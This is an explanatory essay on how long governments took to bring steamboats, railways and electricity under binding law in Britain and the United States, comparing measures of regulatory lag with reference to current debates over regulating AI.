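# The Historical Timing of Binding Regulation for Transformative Technologies

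## What counts as binding regulation, and how is its delay measured?

The historical timing of regulation is the study of how long governments took to put new technologies under enforceable law, and why some took much longer than others. Most of the work concerns railways, electricity and the automobile. The subject has lately drawn a wider public because people who argue over rules for artificial intelligence often appeal to precedent, usually by citing the number of years between a technology and a law. That number is easy to get wrong, since neither a technology nor a body of law arrives on a single day.

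### The terms

Binding regulation means rules that a public authority makes and firms must obey or face a penalty. Industry pledges, ministry guidance and standards that engineers agree among themselves do not count, even if firms follow them faithfully. An engineers' standard becomes binding if a legislature copies it into a statute and attaches a fine. Court judgments are harder to classify. A passenger scalded on a boat who sues its owner also relies on public authority, and the owner may have to pay. But the court acts after the injury and between two parties, while an inspection rule applies to every owner beforehand. Counts of regulatory delay usually leave out the law of damages, which makes the early years of a technology look more lawless than they were.

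Safety regulation aims to prevent injury through inspection, equipment standards and operator licences. Economic regulation governs prices, service, ownership and market entry, usually to check monopoly power. Railways came under both. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* notes that governments regulated rates and worker safety, which were effects of railways in use, but not the tracks and switches. An industry can come under the two kinds of regulation decades apart, so a figure for "railroad regulation" means little unless it specifies whether the regulation was economic or safety-related.

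The date when regulation began also depends on whose law counts. A city ordinance is binding, but only inside the city. Philadelphia's City Council opened the first investigation of an American steamboat explosion in 1817, according to Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, but no rule followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* traces state inspection laws back to Alabama's of 1826 and judges them virtually ineffective, because boats travelled beyond the states whose laws applied to them. Charleston ordered inspections after the steam packet *Home* sank off Cape Hatteras in 1837, killing 95 passengers. A historian can therefore date the start of steamboat law to 1826 or to 1838, when Congress first acted on passenger safety.

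A transformative technology is one that changes production and daily life across much of the economy. According to Brookings, the transformation lies more in the secondary effects an invention makes possible than in the invention itself. Nobody can observe these effects until the technology has spread, so historians identify transformative technologies in hindsight. Legislators at the time could not do this, which makes delay awkward to measure. The steamboat might not qualify separately, since one could call it a single application of the steam engine. It is still a good worked example because its sequence of laws is complete and the text of each Act survives.

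### Choosing the two ends

Regulatory lag is the time between a stated starting point and a stated legal event. Without both, "regulation took decades" has no definite meaning.

Measuring from invention gives the longest delay, but it includes years in which there was hardly anything to regulate. John Fitch demonstrated a working steamboat on the Delaware in 1787, but he could not carry passengers or freight more cheaply than a horse could, and the business failed. First commercial use is a better starting point for most purposes because it usually has a date and is roughly when the paying public is first exposed to the risk. Mass adoption is closer to when a legislature might reasonably notice a problem, but it has no natural threshold, so writers choose different ones. For some technologies, counting from when half of households own one, instead of a tenth, shortens the measured delay by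 a generation.

The delay could be measured to the first statute, which is easy to date but may not have been enforced. The first effectively enforced rule is a more meaningful endpoint, but identifying it requires judgment about facts outside the statute book, such as whether inspectors existed, who paid them and whether accidents fell. A comprehensive national regime, with one authority over nearly the whole industry, comes later still, and people can disagree about what counts as comprehensive.

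The measured delay also depends, to a lesser extent, on whether it ends when a law passes or when it takes effect. Congress enacted its second major steamboat law in August 1852, but most of its provisions did not apply until January 1853 in the western river and Gulf districts and March 1853 elsewhere. A few months make little difference to a delay of half a century, but they could be a large part of the delay for a recent technology.

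### American steamboats, 1807 to 1871

Robert Fulton's steamboat, commonly known as the *Clermont*, made its first trip from New York City to Albany in 1807, taking 62 hours. Voulgaris calls it the first commercially successful steamship built in the United States. Boiler explosions increased as steamboats multiplied. Crews sometimes caused them by deliberately tampering with the safety valve to win a race, so that the boiler held more steam than it should.

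Congress knew about boiler explosions well before it legislated. A Senate committee reported on them in May 1832. It said the choice between sail and steam, or between high and low pressure, raised "questions with which it is believed Congress have nothing to do", but it still proposed federal inspectors. President Andrew Jackson asked for "precautionary and penal legislation" the following year, but Congress passed nothing.

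In the spring of 1838, three steamers exploded in under three months. The most notorious was the *Moselle*, which exploded while leaving Cincinnati on April 25. Voulgaris gives 136 dead; Invention & Technology reports more than 300 passengers and 117 survivors, which would mean over 180 deaths. Some members of Congress wanted to ban high-pressure engines until engineers understood the explosions better, but the majority settled for inspection. The law passed on July 7, which was 73 days after the *Moselle* exploded and 31 years after Fulton's first trip.

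The result, the U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, was binding regulation by any definition. An owner who ran a steamboat without the new licence forfeited $500, half of it to the informer. A captain, engineer or pilot whose negligence killed someone was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years of hard labor. In a lawsuit, a burst boiler by itself counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner showed otherwise. The Act also set the number of boats a steamboat had to carry on larger waters and required signal lights at night.

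The law did not define a safe boiler. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to state whether in their opinion a boiler was "sound and fit for use", but Congress specified no test pressure or thickness of iron. The owner applied for the inspection and paid the inspector five dollars for it, so inspectors had little incentive to refuse approval. No one licensed the crew. Owners had to employ a competent number of "experienced and skilful engineers", and those who did not were liable for damage to passengers' property after an explosion.

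On July 28, 1852, the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson while racing another boat, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a new steamboat Act 33 days later, on August 30, 45 years after 1807. Congress was probably not responding to this fire alone. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven boiler explosions and over 700 deaths in the eight months before the law, while Voulgaris gives a toll of more than 700 for the years from 1847 to 1852. On either count, the *Henry Clay* fire came at the end of a series of disasters. The Act also has 44 sections, with separate pay scales for inspectors at 25 ports or districts, so it is unlikely to have been drafted in a month.

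The Act of 1852 added the numerical standards missing from the law of 1838. Inspectors now had to test each boiler hydrostatically, by filling it with water and raising the pressure to see whether it held. The standard was a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of iron plate a quarter of an inch thick. Its working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch, and it had to withstand 165 in the test. Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with this standard. Plate makers had to stamp their iron with their name and its quality, so that inspectors could tell what a boiler was made of.

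The Act regulated people as well as boilers. Pilots and engineers on passenger steamers needed a one-year licence, which inspectors could revoke. The inspectors drew government salaries and lost their office if they took any other fee. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee the local boards.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers, finds a dramatic initial drop in explosions after the 1852 law and no such effect from the 1838 law. This is some evidence that the second law worked where the first had not, so the date of first regulation is 1852 if the term means the first effective rule.

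The system still had gaps. It covered only passenger steamers, and exempted ferries, tugs and towing boats. Its nine supervisors also had no chief. Voulgaris quotes a Treasury agent who complained in 1855 that "a body with nine heads" is a monster. The supervisors met once a year to agree on rules for themselves and the local boards, then each applied the law in his own district as he saw fit.

In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis, in the worst marine disaster in American history. Its legal capacity was 376 passengers, but it was carrying more than 2,400, most of them Union soldiers on their way home from Confederate prison camps. Estimates of the dead run from about 1,500 to 1,800. The 1852 Act already forbade steamers to take more passengers than their certificates allowed, on pain of repaying the fare plus ten dollars a head, but enforcement failed. Congress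 took almost six years after the disaster to reorganize the steamboat inspection service.

Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life* on February 28, 1871, 64 years after Fulton's 1807 steamboat trip. Under the act, the supervising inspectors met as a board in Washington each January, together with a supervising inspector-general. The codified statute, *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, gave this officer a salary of $3,500 and made him responsible for supervising the inspection laws under the Secretary of the Treasury. The board's rules had "the force of law" once the Secretary approved them. This was perhaps the most important change, because the standards for boilers and equipment could now keep up with engineering without a new act of Congress each time. The law also extended licensing to captains and chief mates, and it covered nearly every steamer on the country's open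 waters, including freight boats but not government vessels, foreign vessels or canal boats.

The table gives the lag in years from three possible starting points. In the bottom row, the lag starts at the Philadelphia inquiry, when a public body first took formal notice of the danger.

| Start of the clock | First federal safety statute (1838) | First statute with working enforcement (1852) | Central national service (1871) |
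|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch's demonstration, 1787 | 51 | 65 | 84 |
| Commercial service, 1807 | 31 | 45 | 64 |
| First inquiry into an explosion, 1817 | 21 | 35 | 54 |

Regulation of the American steamboat therefore took between 21 and 84 years, and each figure in that range is correct under its own definitions. The column headings also involve choices. A note beneath the 1852 Act lists earlier federal acts "relating to the same subject" going back to 1812, only five years after the *Clermont*. The 1838 law counts as the first only because it was the first that Congress devoted to passenger safety. Published figures can also be wrong. Voulgaris puts the first Act 25 years after Fulton's launch, but the dates in the same history give 31.

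Most people asking about the delay want to know how long passengers travelled without effective federal protection, and 45 years seems the most defensible answer. But this long legal delay does not appear to have been a period of rising risk. The study of the western rivers finds that boiler safety per person-mile improved steadily from the beginning, before either law, and suggests that the federal government may have done more good by paying for research on boilers and spreading the results than by regulating them. Congress had authorized tests of boiler-safety inventions on June 28, 1838, nine days before it passed its first inspection law.

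### The claim that Congress takes decades

In August 2023, the New York Times article *The U.S. Regulates Cars, Radio and TV. When Will It Regulate A.I.?* made the common argument that comprehensive federal law on advanced AI was unlikely to come soon, because Congress and federal agencies have often needed decades to make rules for revolutionary technologies. Its railway example measures the delay from the first public steam train to when Congress gave the government power over railroad prices, more than half a century later. This is the interval from first commercial use to the first federal economic regulation, and it excludes state law and safety regulation.

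The first federal steamboat statute came 31 years after the first commercial service, so the delay still lasted decades. Legal Planet's *Revisiting the Origin of the Administrative State* (2012) cites the steamboat boiler rules as the oldest federal safety regulation. They preceded the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroad regulator that Congress created in 1887, by 49 years. The article also reports that the legal historian Jerry Mashaw has shown that many well-informed people are mistaken in believing that the American administrative state began with the Commission. Using economic regulation as the endpoint for measuring delay reflects that belief. A survey that begins with railroad rates will miss the boiler rules and make Congress look slower to regulate at all than it was.

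Whether "often" is accurate also depends on which technologies are sampled, since choosing famous slow cases will make regulation look slow. Most importantly, the claim is only about Congress. Alabama had a steamboat inspection law in force by 1827, eleven years before the first federal one, though by all accounts it did little to protect passengers.

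## When did railways come under binding rules, and what made it possible?

Britain and the United States both had commercial steam railways by the end of 1830, but national regulation began with safety in Britain and with rates in the United States. Parliament passed a general safety law in 1840 but had little success controlling charges for decades. Congress set up a commission to regulate rates in 1887 and did not regulate safety equipment until 1893. In both countries, officials could demand information from the companies long before they had much control over equipment or prices.

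### Britain's first inspectors

The Stockton and Darlington Railway, opened in 1825, and the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, were both subject to some law from the start. A railway company needed its own private Act of Parliament before it could buy land or cross a public road. In return, Parliament capped the toll for using the track, but not what the company could charge for carrying passengers or freight. According to Bailey (2003), in *Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain*, Parliament seems to have believed that several firms would run trains on the same route and that competition would bring those charges down.

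James Morrison, a wealthy draper, told the House of Commons in May 1836 that this would not work. He argued that the first company to link two towns would take the best route, and if a rival appeared, it could cut its charges until the rival gave up, then raise them again. Morrison wanted every future railway Act to let Parliament revise the charges periodically. He would have preferred permanent railway commissioners, but an uproar over the Poor Law Commissioners had made another such body politically impossible. Parliament adopted none of his ideas at the time.

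In 1839 traders petitioned the Commons against the London and Birmingham Railway. The select committee that took up their complaint found that a rival carrier might have a legal right to use the track but nowhere to water its engine or pick up passengers. It also thought that safety required a single management on each line. The committee therefore accepted that railways would be monopolies and concluded that the public needed protection from them.

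The first general railway statute followed on August 10, 1840. The *Railway Regulation Act 1840* (vLex) required a company to give the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, a month's notice before opening a line, or face a penalty of £20 a day. The Board could send inspectors onto any railway and demand returns of traffic, charges and accidents that caused injury. No one who had been a railway director or officer within the past year could become an inspector. Bailey reports that the original bill would also have opened the companies' accounts to the government, but members attacked this in Parliament and only the safety provisions survived. The new Railway Department had a staff of three: a statistician, an engineer and a lawyer.

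In 1841, an inspector could report a dangerous line but could not keep it closed. The *Railway Regulation Act 1842* let the Board postpone a line's opening for a month if an inspector reported that it would endanger the public, and do so again after each further inspection until the danger was gone. A company that opened the line anyway forfeited £20 a day. Companies also had to report within 48 hours any accident that seriously injured a member of the public. To encourage candor, Parliament barred the accident returns that the Board requested from being used as evidence in court.

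Part of the 1842 law was based on experience with railways. The Peel Web reproduces a February 1842 report in which the Railway Department classified the injuries that companies had reported under the 1840 Act. In the new statute, Parliament cited "experience" as its reason for requiring level-crossing gates to be closed across the road instead of the railway, and for abolishing a four-ton limit on carriages, since heavier ones had often proved safer.

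The Board did use its power to postpone openings. In July 1858, according to a letter on ekeving.se, it ordered the Belfast and County Down Railway to delay opening its line from Comber to Ballynahinch by a month, after Lieutenant-Colonel Yolland had inspected it. The company had already promised in writing never to run more than one engine at a time there, or two if coupled together. Counting from 1830, it took 10 years for British railways to come under an enforceable national safety law, and 12 for officials to gain the power to stop a dangerous opening. That power ended once the line was open.

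### Gladstone's Act of 1844

In 1844, promoters brought Parliament enough railway bills to extend the country's 2,000 miles of track by half if they all passed. Many of the bills were for mergers. William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, had noticed that earlier mergers led to higher charges. A select committee proposed that the state should be able to buy any new line 15 years after its authorization, or cut its charges if profits reached a set level. The committee also proposed that every new line should have to run a cheap daily train with covered carriages.

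The companies fought the bill before its second reading, as the debate in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows. Railway directors from all the principal lines met in London to press for its withdrawal, and a deputation that claimed to represent £50 million of capital asked the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, to wait a year. Their allies in the Commons complained that the committee had heard the wrong witnesses, that members had had three weeks to read a huge volume of evidence, and that the key resolution had passed the committee by only six votes to four, and they mostly avoided defending monopoly. One supporter of the bill, a Mr. Wallace, said he had heard that the "railway interest" in the House meant to stop the discussion, and would try to postpone it if it lacked the votes.

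Gladstone had little help from his own side. Bailey describes Gladstone's cabinet colleagues as indifferent at best. Peel thought the threat of competition was the natural control on railways, and he was reluctant to disturb companies that had invested on the faith of earlier Acts. Many people shared this reluctance, regarding a private Act as a contract between Parliament and the shareholders and any later obligation as a breach of it. The Spectator reported on July 13 that Gladstone had blamed the opposition on parliamentary solicitors in search of work, and commented that his tone had done the bill little good.

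The Act passed on August 9, and the text in the Irish Statute Book's *Railway Regulation Act 1844* has so many conditions that the state could hardly have used its new powers:

- The waiting period rose from 15 years to 21, counted from the January after each line's own Act. Bailey dates the first possible purchase to 1865, but on this wording it was January 1866.
- The Treasury could lower charges only on a line that had averaged profits of 10 percent for three years. It then had to guarantee the shareholders that 10 percent for as long as the lower charges lasted.
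- It could buy a line at any level of profit (Bailey wrongly applies the 10 percent test here too), but for 25 times the average annual profit, and an arbitrator could raise the price if profits were low.
- Neither power could be used until Parliament had passed another Act to provide the money.
- Both applied only to lines authorized from 1844 onward.

The July campaign explains only part of this. Ministers had said early in the year that existing companies were safe, and the committee's plan was for new lines. But the longer wait came after the committee's report, and the Commons also struck out a clause that would have given coaches free access to station yards. Railways were returning about 4 percent by 1865, so the power to cut charges could not be used when the wait ended, and Parliament never used the option to purchase.

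The cheap trains were more successful. Each company under the Act had to run at least one train each way every weekday at no more than a penny a mile, stopping at every station on request and averaging 12 miles an hour. Third-class passengers got seats and protection from the weather. Companies that refused faced a penalty of up to £20 a day, and Parliament removed the tax on these fares. The requirement applied to older companies as soon as Parliament extended or amended their powers, and Bailey notes that most lines were being extended at the time. This avoided the objection about vested rights, because companies asking Parliament for new powers had little ground to object to new conditions.

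### Forty-five years of advice

For the next few decades the Board of Trade relied on similar bargaining. When two Lancashire companies sought to merge in 1858, it suggested that they build a new station at Wigan, and they wrote the commitment into their own bill. The Board could also embarrass a company by asking questions. In 1842 a commuter complained that he paid 2s from Ponders End to London, although separate fares for the two halves of the journey came to 1s 8d. When the Board asked about this, the company replied that it had decided to make the fares consistent anyway.

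This worked only when a company needed a favor or disliked publicity. In the early 1850s a select committee recommended that Parliament discourage mergers, but the London and North Western and the Great Western together absorbed 52 other companies from 1850 to 1875. Railway directors often sat in Parliament, and from 1847 *Bradshaw's Railway Almanack* printed an annual list of them. One such director, L. L. Dillwyn, was still arguing in 1870 that the companies' original Acts were a bargain and that adding to the companies' liabilities would not be right.

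Safety law grew mainly by giving inspectors more power to obtain information. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* (Irish Statute Book) let them summon railway staff and demand documents. It also extended the inspection of new railways to lines added to existing railways. But an inspector who traced a collision to bad signalling could only recommend better signalling. The inspection of new works also had limits. The Tay Bridge had been open for 20 months when it collapsed under a train in December 1879, with 75 people aboard. Critics then faulted the Board of Trade for certifying that a line met the Act without vouching for the standard of construction.

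By the 1870s the inspectors were recommending three improvements in particular. Block working divided a line into sections and kept a second train out of a section until the first had left it. Railways had previously waited a set number of minutes between trains, which was safe only if the first train kept moving. Interlocking connected the levers for points and signals so that a signalman could not show a clear signal for a route that was set against the train. A continuous brake acted on the whole train instead of only the engine and the guard's van. The inspectors also wanted this brake to be automatic, so that it would come on by itself if the train broke apart.

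On August 30, 1877, the Board told the companies in a circular that there was no reason for further delay over brakes. In 1878 Parliament passed the Railway Returns (Continuous Brakes) Act, which the Irish Statute Book lists among the safety enactments. As its title suggests, the Act required companies to file returns about continuous brakes but did not require them to fit any.

### Armagh

On June 12, 1889, an excursion train carrying mostly schoolchildren stalled on a steep hill near Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew decided to take it over the top in two parts. The Great Northern Railway of Ireland used a simple vacuum brake, which could not hold carriages once they were detached from the engine, and ten of them ran back down the hill. According to Lurgan Ancestry, a local-history site, the next train had already left Armagh, because the required 20 minutes had passed and station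 staff had no way of knowing the line was blocked. The collision killed 78 people and injured 260.

Six days later Francis Channing, a Liberal MP who had campaigned on railway safety, questioned the President of the Board of Trade, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, who accepted Channing's figures as practically correct (Hansard, June 18). On English lines, 18 percent of the rolling stock had no continuous brake and another 22 percent had one that did not meet the Board's conditions. On Scottish lines, 40 percent of vehicles had no continuous brake. After twelve years of advice, about 60 percent of English stock had proper brakes. The company on whose line the accident happened had no engine or carriage with a compliant brake, and it used block working on only 23 of its 518 miles (Hansard, July 15).

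Channing also asked about legislation that the minister had already promised, so Armagh sped up an existing plan, but it did not remove the opposition. On July 23, according to Hansard, Hicks Beach reported "very large and persistent opposition" to clauses on couplings and offered to drop them, but one member objected and the bill stalled. Labor representatives in the Commons signed a memorial in its favor. Hansard also records that two days later Channing asked whether the government would schedule the bill for an hour when "individual obstructors" could not defeat it. Hicks Beach withdrew the bill and introduced a shorter one on July 30.

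The coupling clauses would have protected railway workers, who had to go between wagons to couple them and were sometimes crushed between the buffers. In the August 2 debate, recorded in Hansard, the member for Crewe, a railway town, blamed the clauses' defeat more on the owners of private wagons than on the railway companies. He thought the original wording had been too strict and the House would accept a milder version. Another member, Brunner, opposed letting officials choose equipment at all. He argued that passengers and workers would be safer in the long run if Parliament left such matters to the people who understood them best, under pressure from public opinion.

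Public opinion had been able to act on the brake question since 1877. Hicks Beach spoke of "recalcitrant" companies, and Channing pointed out that the Brighton company had published a list of serious accidents that its automatic brakes had prevented. This split in the industry probably made the law easier to pass, because companies that had already paid for good brakes had little reason to defend those that had not.

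The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, is dated August 30, exactly twelve years after the brake circular and 79 days after the accident. By comparison, Congress passed its first steamboat law 73 days after the *Moselle* exploded. Section 1 of the Act empowered the Board to order companies to adopt block working, interlocking and continuous brakes on passenger lines within a time limit, after hearing any company entitled to a hearing. The Act did not itself impose these measures, although it is usually summarized as having done so. The Board could allow exceptions, but the Act set the requirements for an adequate brake, including that it apply itself if its connection failed and be in daily use.

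Hicks Beach read out inspectors' findings on 16 accidents at sidings in 1888. The inspectors attributed three to the lack of proper block working and two to the lack of an efficient continuous brake. In another two they drew attention to overlong working hours. Missing equipment therefore accounted for a minority of these accidents, although Armagh showed how bad one with that cause could be. These figures cover a single year before the Act, so they cannot show how many lives it saved afterward.

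### American railroads and the states

State legislatures chartered most American railroads, so the states were also the first to regulate them. The network soon outgrew state regulation. It expanded from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026).

Massachusetts created an expert railroad commission in 1869. It worked mainly by investigating and publicizing problems, and had little power to give orders. On August 26, 1871, a locomotive ran into the back of a stationary train at Revere, near Boston, killing 29 passengers. The railroad was liable for negligence, but Caputo quotes the investigation's finding that "the corporation had broken no existing law".

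Farmers in the Midwest were more concerned about prices. A railroad that faced competition between two cities might carry grain cheaply on that route, then recover the money by charging more to farmers at stations along the way, who had no other line to use. Farmers organized through the Grange, an association founded in 1867, and many local merchants shared their complaint. In the early 1870s, Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed laws known as the Granger laws, which capped railroad rates or created commissions with the power to cap them.

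The companies challenged these laws in court as a taking of their property, and lost in 1877. In *Munn v. Illinois*, which concerned the charges of a Chicago grain warehouse, the Supreme Court held that a state could limit prices in a business "affected with a public interest". It upheld railroad rate laws on the same day. By then, Minnesota and Wisconsin had weakened their laws under pressure from the railroads.

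The states lost much of this power in October 1886. The Wabash railroad had charged more to carry goods to New York from Gilman, Illinois, than from Peoria, which was farther away. Illinois law forbade this, but the Supreme Court ruled in the *Wabash* case that a state could not regulate a journey that crossed its borders. After the ruling, no public authority limited interstate rates. Caputo explains that this mattered so much to shippers because rates within one state could ruin farmers in the next, and a railroad that faced strict limits in one state could recover its losses on interstate traffic.

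### A federal commission, with and without power

Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act on February 4, 1887, a little over three months after *Wabash*. It had been considering bills for about a decade. Representative John Reagan of Texas, who spoke for many southern and western farmers, wanted a list of forbidden practices that shippers could enforce in ordinary courts. Senator Shelby Cullom of Illinois wanted an expert commission with more discretion, which the railroads disliked less. The final Act combined the two. It required "just and reasonable" rates, banned secret rebates, and outlawed pools, in which competing railroads divided up the traffic or the revenue. It also restricted charging more for a short haul than for a longer one on the same line. The Act created a five-member Interstate Commerce Commission that could call witnesses, examine books and demand uniform reports.

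The Commission interpreted the requirement that rates be reasonable as authority to set them. In 1897 the Supreme Court sided with the railroads in a case involving the Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific. It held that setting future rates was a legislative power, which Congress could give to a commission only in explicit words. The Commission could still condemn an existing rate but could not set a new one, so a railroad could replace the condemned rate with one nearly as high. The historian Thomas McCraw, quoted by Caputo, judged that such defeats had reduced the Commission to "a mere collector of data" by the late 1890s.

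In the Hepburn Act of 1906, Congress explicitly gave the Commission the power to set a maximum rate after a shipper complained. President Theodore Roosevelt and organized shippers pushed for the law, while the railroads ran a publicity campaign against it and their allies in the Senate tried to give judges a broad power to review the Commission's orders. In 1910 the Mann-Elkins Act strengthened the law further, and the Supreme Court accepted that judges should not second-guess the wisdom of the Commission's decisions unless those decisions were so arbitrary as to be invalid.

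Congress first passed a law to control railroad rates in 1887, but the courts had largely stripped it of its force within ten years. Effective federal control began in 1906, 19 years after the first law. Steamboat regulation had followed a similar course, with a weak first statute in 1838 and a working one 14 years later.

### Brakes and couplers

Safety equipment came before Congress as a separate issue, and this time the main victims were workers. To join most freight cars, trainmen stood between them, guided a metal link into place and dropped a pin through it. To stop the train, they ran along the roofs and turned a brake wheel on each car. Accidents in this work usually killed or maimed one man at a time, so no single disaster forced Congress to act as Armagh had forced Parliament. Inventors had already produced automatic couplers and air brakes, but a coupler was of limited use to a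 railroad unless it fitted other companies' cars.

The railroad brotherhoods, the train crews' unions, wanted a federal rule, as did Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and former state railroad commissioner who campaigned on the issue for years. President Benjamin Harrison supported them in 1889, comparing the danger of the work to that faced by a soldier in wartime. The companies objected to the cost and the speed of the change. In March 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required automatic couplers and power brakes on trains in interstate traffic and set a fine of $100 for each violation. The railroads had until 1898 to comply, and the Commission then extended the deadline to August 1900. The lag is seven years longer if it is measured to when the law took effect.

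### Did the railroads want to be regulated?

In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that railroad executives were the most important advocates of federal regulation from the 1870s to the First World War, because competition was ruining them. Most early histories had instead treated the Act of 1887 as a victory of farmers and shippers over the railroads. Executives had tried to keep rates up through pools, but members cheated and the pools collapsed into rate wars. A federal agency could enforce the stability that private agreements could not, and it might also protect the companies from harsher state laws. Kolko's book became a standard example for theories of regulatory capture.

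He had some good evidence. A number of railroad leaders told Congress that they would accept a commission, and major railroads supported the Elkins Act of 1903, which strengthened the ban on rebates. They had reason to, since rebates were discounts that powerful shippers had extracted from them.

But it would be odd for the railroads to have asked for the Act of 1887. Above all, they wanted legal, enforceable pools, and Congress banned pools outright. The short-haul clause also restricted a form of pricing that many of them depended on. Caputo, who draws on Elizabeth Sanders's *Roots of Reform*, attributes the Commission to decades of farmers' mobilization, the Granger laws and conflict within the parties over the terms of federal control. This explanation fits the order of events better, because the demand for regulation came through state legislatures that the railroads were fighting, and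 it reached Congress in Reagan's bill before many executives had accepted that some federal law was likely.

The companies' later conduct is also hard to reconcile with Kolko's thesis. They spent the 1890s in court stripping the Commission of power over rates, and then tried to stop the Hepburn Act from restoring it. Some of them may have wanted a weak commission and used litigation to get one, but even then the pressure for a strong commission came from elsewhere. The strengthened Commission also did not behave much like a cartel manager, since it rejected the railroads' requests for general rate increases in 1911.

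I would not go so far as to say that the railroads had no influence on the design.

The railroads preferred Cullom's commission to Reagan's fixed prohibitions, which probably helped put a commission into the Act. Kolko's account therefore best explains the choice of a commission in 1887 and the Elkins Act, but it does badly at explaining the ban on pools and the Hepburn Act, the parts of federal control that cost the railroads most.

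### The two countries compared

The table counts from 1830 in both countries and covers national law only.

| Legal event | Britain | Years | United States | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First general railway safety law | 1840 | 10 | 1893 | 63 |
| First general law on fares or rates | 1844 | 14 | 1887 | 57 |
| Law on automatic train brakes | 1889 (power to order) | 59 | 1893 (direct requirement) | 63 |
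| Explicit public power to set rates | 1844 (new lines only, never used) | 14 | 1906 | 76 |

Britain looks about half a century faster in the first two rows but only four years faster in the third. The early British lead owes a lot to the private Acts. Every company needed the national Parliament's approval before it could build, so Parliament had to consider terms from the beginning, and it had no rival government to contend with. Congress could leave railroads to the states until 1886, when the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate interstate rates. But the private Acts also gave British shareholders their best argument against any later rule, which helps explain why Parliament introduced inspectors within 10 years but took another 49 to let them require brakes.

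Both countries legislated quickly in the end, Britain 79 days after the Armagh disaster and the United States a little over three months after the *Wabash* decision. Both legislatures already had proposals to work from and had heard complaints for years. A court decision prompted regulation of American rates much as a disaster prompted regulation of British brakes, so a long delay can end without a sudden accident.

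British and American outcomes differed most clearly on couplings. Hicks Beach dropped them from his bill in July 1889 to save the rest, while American trainmen won a coupler law less than four years later. Parliament did not pass a general law on accidents to railway workers until 1900.

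## When did electricity come under binding rules, and what made it possible?

Britain had a national electricity law within about a year of its first public power station. The United States did not pass a comprehensive federal law until 53 years after Edison's first central station opened, though states and cities acted much sooner. In 1884, New York passed a law requiring electric wires to be put underground. In both countries, companies needed permission to use the streets, which let public authorities set terms before many people had electric light.

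### The Electric Lighting Act of 1882

Bowers, in *The Rise of the Electricity Supply Industry*, dates the start of the British industry to about 1880 and notes that several street-lighting companies were supplying private houses by 1882. The engineer William Siemens set up a central station in the village of Godalming in 1881, and Edison opened one at Holborn Viaduct in London in March 1882. The Electric Lighting Act followed on August 18 that year.

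Parliament moved early partly because electricity promoters needed its authority, as railway promoters had. A company could not dig up public streets to lay cables without it. In 1879 a select committee recommended that local authorities should be able to lay cables themselves or let companies do so. F. W. Beauchamp Gordon, in a hostile essay in *A Plea for Liberty* (1891), reports that seven local bodies then obtained private Acts to borrow money for experiments, usually £5,000. By the session of 1882 the Commons had a large number of electric lighting bills to consider, and a general Act would spare it from settling the terms of each one.

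The Act gave suppliers two ways to get permission. The Board of Trade could grant a seven-year licence if the local authority consented or, without that consent, make a provisional order that Parliament then had to confirm. Either could include conditions on safety, prices and the area of supply. Safety and economic regulation of electricity therefore began together in Britain.

The most disputed clause let the local authority force a company to sell to it after 21 years. The price was the value of the plant at the time, with nothing for goodwill or future profits. For example, a company might have spent £50,000 on machinery that had since worn down to a value of £20,000 but earned £8,000 a year. An investor might have paid £100,000 for that business, but the authority would owe about £20,000.

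Joseph Chamberlain, the minister responsible, had dealt with a gas monopoly as mayor of Birmingham. He expected electricity to become another local monopoly and wanted the public to share in its success. The physicist Lord Rayleigh, reviewing the Act's history in the Lords in 1886, said that the bill had originally allowed companies only seven years (Hansard). The Commons raised this to 15, and the government defended that figure in the Lords by noting that a patent lasted only 14 (Hansard). The Lords preferred 21. When the bill returned to the Commons, Sir John Jenkins complained that 15 had already been a compromise between the government and the companies (Hansard).

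### Did the Act slow British electrification?

The Board of Trade granted 69 provisional orders in 1883, four in 1884 and only one in the next four years. *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025) reports that nobody was supplying electricity under the Act in 1884. Britain had a binding national law, but the few companies selling electricity operated outside it.

Rayleigh blamed the purchase clause. Investors would bear the whole loss if a company failed, while the town could buy a successful one at a poor price. He thought a longer term would not completely solve the problem, because a company would start small and raise more money as demand grew, but investors would be reluctant to pay for new machinery late in the term. He proposed regulating electricity like gas, with a duty to supply anyone within 25 yards of a main and a sliding scale that allowed higher dividends if prices fell.

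In 1888 Parliament chose the simpler remedy, extending the term to 42 years and requiring towns to pay for the plant as part of a working business. This gave companies more security once they had permission, but Parliament also gave towns more power to refuse it by making provisional orders subject to local consent. Investors floated many new supply companies around the time of the change, and the Board granted 74 orders in 1890.

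Kennedy and Delargy accept that the Act inhibited investment, but put more weight on a stock-market crash. In 1882 electrical companies raised £2.2 million from the public in Britain, about half of it for Anglo-American Brush and the firms that had bought rights to its arc lamps. That August, as Parliament was passing the Act, the Brush directors used the money from those rights to pay shareholders a 100 percent dividend and themselves a bonus. In December they demanded more money from the shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. By the end of 1885 all but one of the firms that had bought Brush rights had gone into liquidation, and they had returned less than a tenth of their shareholders' cash.

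In *Shorting the Future?* (2020), the same historians had already used share prices to test the conventional explanations, and found that regulation and competition from gas had an "imperceptible impact" on the industry's stock-market launch in 1882. This is good evidence that the Act did not cause the crash, but it does not show whether the Act discouraged companies that might have started later. Cheap gas probably also slowed the industry's growth. In addition, Siemens died in November 1883, and his brother in Berlin moved the family's electrical engineering work there.

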